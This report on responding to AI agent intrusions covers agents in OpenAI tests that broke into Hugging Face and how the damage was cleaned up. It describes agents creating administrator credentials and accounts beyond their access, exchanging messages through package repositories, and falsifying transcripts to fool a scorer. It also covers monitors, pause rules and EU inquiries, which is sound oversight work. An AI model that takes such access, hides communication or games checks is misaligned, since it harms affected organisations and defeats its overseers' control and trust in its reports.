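To revoke the agents' credentials, responders have to find those the agents were given, those they discovered and those they created. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier runs had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking individual credentials is therefore not enough if an agent still has the key for creating more. Responders also have to assume that the 956 secrets the agents read are compromised.

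OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories they had used to exchange messages. An account that an agent creates secretly won't be in the register, so responders have to compare the register with the accounts in each affected system. OpenAI deleted the administrator account from 19 July about eight hours after an agent created it. It also rebuilt the affected cluster, database and storage, because responders can't be sure they have found every change an intruder made.

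Clean-up can destroy evidence. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the compromised service's storage before replacing the service. It later saved the files from the outside storage account before removing them from public view. If responders had deleted those files without saving them, they might not have found the credentials that linked the two investigations.

The agents' own transcripts also needed checking. METR found that agents trying to fool the test's automated scorer had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used. The two findings may concern different records, but they are a good reason to compare transcripts with the logs of the systems the agents used.

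Finally, responders have to notify others. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and reported the flaws in Artifactory to its developer, JFrog. Hugging Face informed law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens while it was still assessing what the attacker had taken. Early notice can be useful even when it is incomplete, because a user can replace a token without knowing who stole it. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

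For the retailer, the same work might begin with a refund agent paying a stranger on a Saturday night. The responder can look up the agent's owner and account in the register, stop the harness from starting new runs and revoke the agent's access to the payment system. Somebody then has to check for subagents and new accounts, save the transcripts and payment records, and contact the payment company and affected customers.

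The organisation also needs to decide when agents may run again. In July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after the second alert. After the third, it allowed models back one workload at a time, with monitoring, review, and restrictions on their prompts and network access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was still pausing some model work in late August.

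### OpenAI's new response times

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its reasoning monitors flag concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show that the alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

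If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause should follow within about an hour of the monitor detecting a serious problem. On 19 July, the first attempt to stop the runs came five and a half hours after the alert. The rule would also have changed the decision on 27 June, if the alert was serious enough to trigger it. Staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed it as a false alarm.

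An hour may still be too long for some attacks. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Response time is also counted only from when the monitor detects something. In July, agents had internet access for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The 30-minute targets therefore help only if the monitor detects problems early. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have done so in July.

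The rule gives responders some discretion over which activity to pause, so they might stop one run while other agents continue to use the same message board. They might also start dismissing alerts too readily if most are false. OpenAI hasn't published how often its staff meet the targets or how many pauses have resulted.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to a page. This fail-closed design seems right for an experiment that can be delayed.

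OpenAI also plans to set escalation rules. These would define which behaviour staff must report, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents, both of which had occurred by late May. The rules would also settle who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve a restart. These were plans in August, and OpenAI's report gives no completion dates.

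### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins, but had not opened a formal investigation of either company by 6 December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests on 14 October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had judged the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' report.

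The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing both companies' replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

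It is unclear whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during the companies' internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far. The Next Web also questions whether the EU's incident-reporting rules cover the research model, which did most of the damage but was never meant for release.

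The requests came about three months after the Hugging Face intrusion. An organisation that normally deletes transcripts after 90 days would have had to suspend deletion when the incident began to be sure it still had them.
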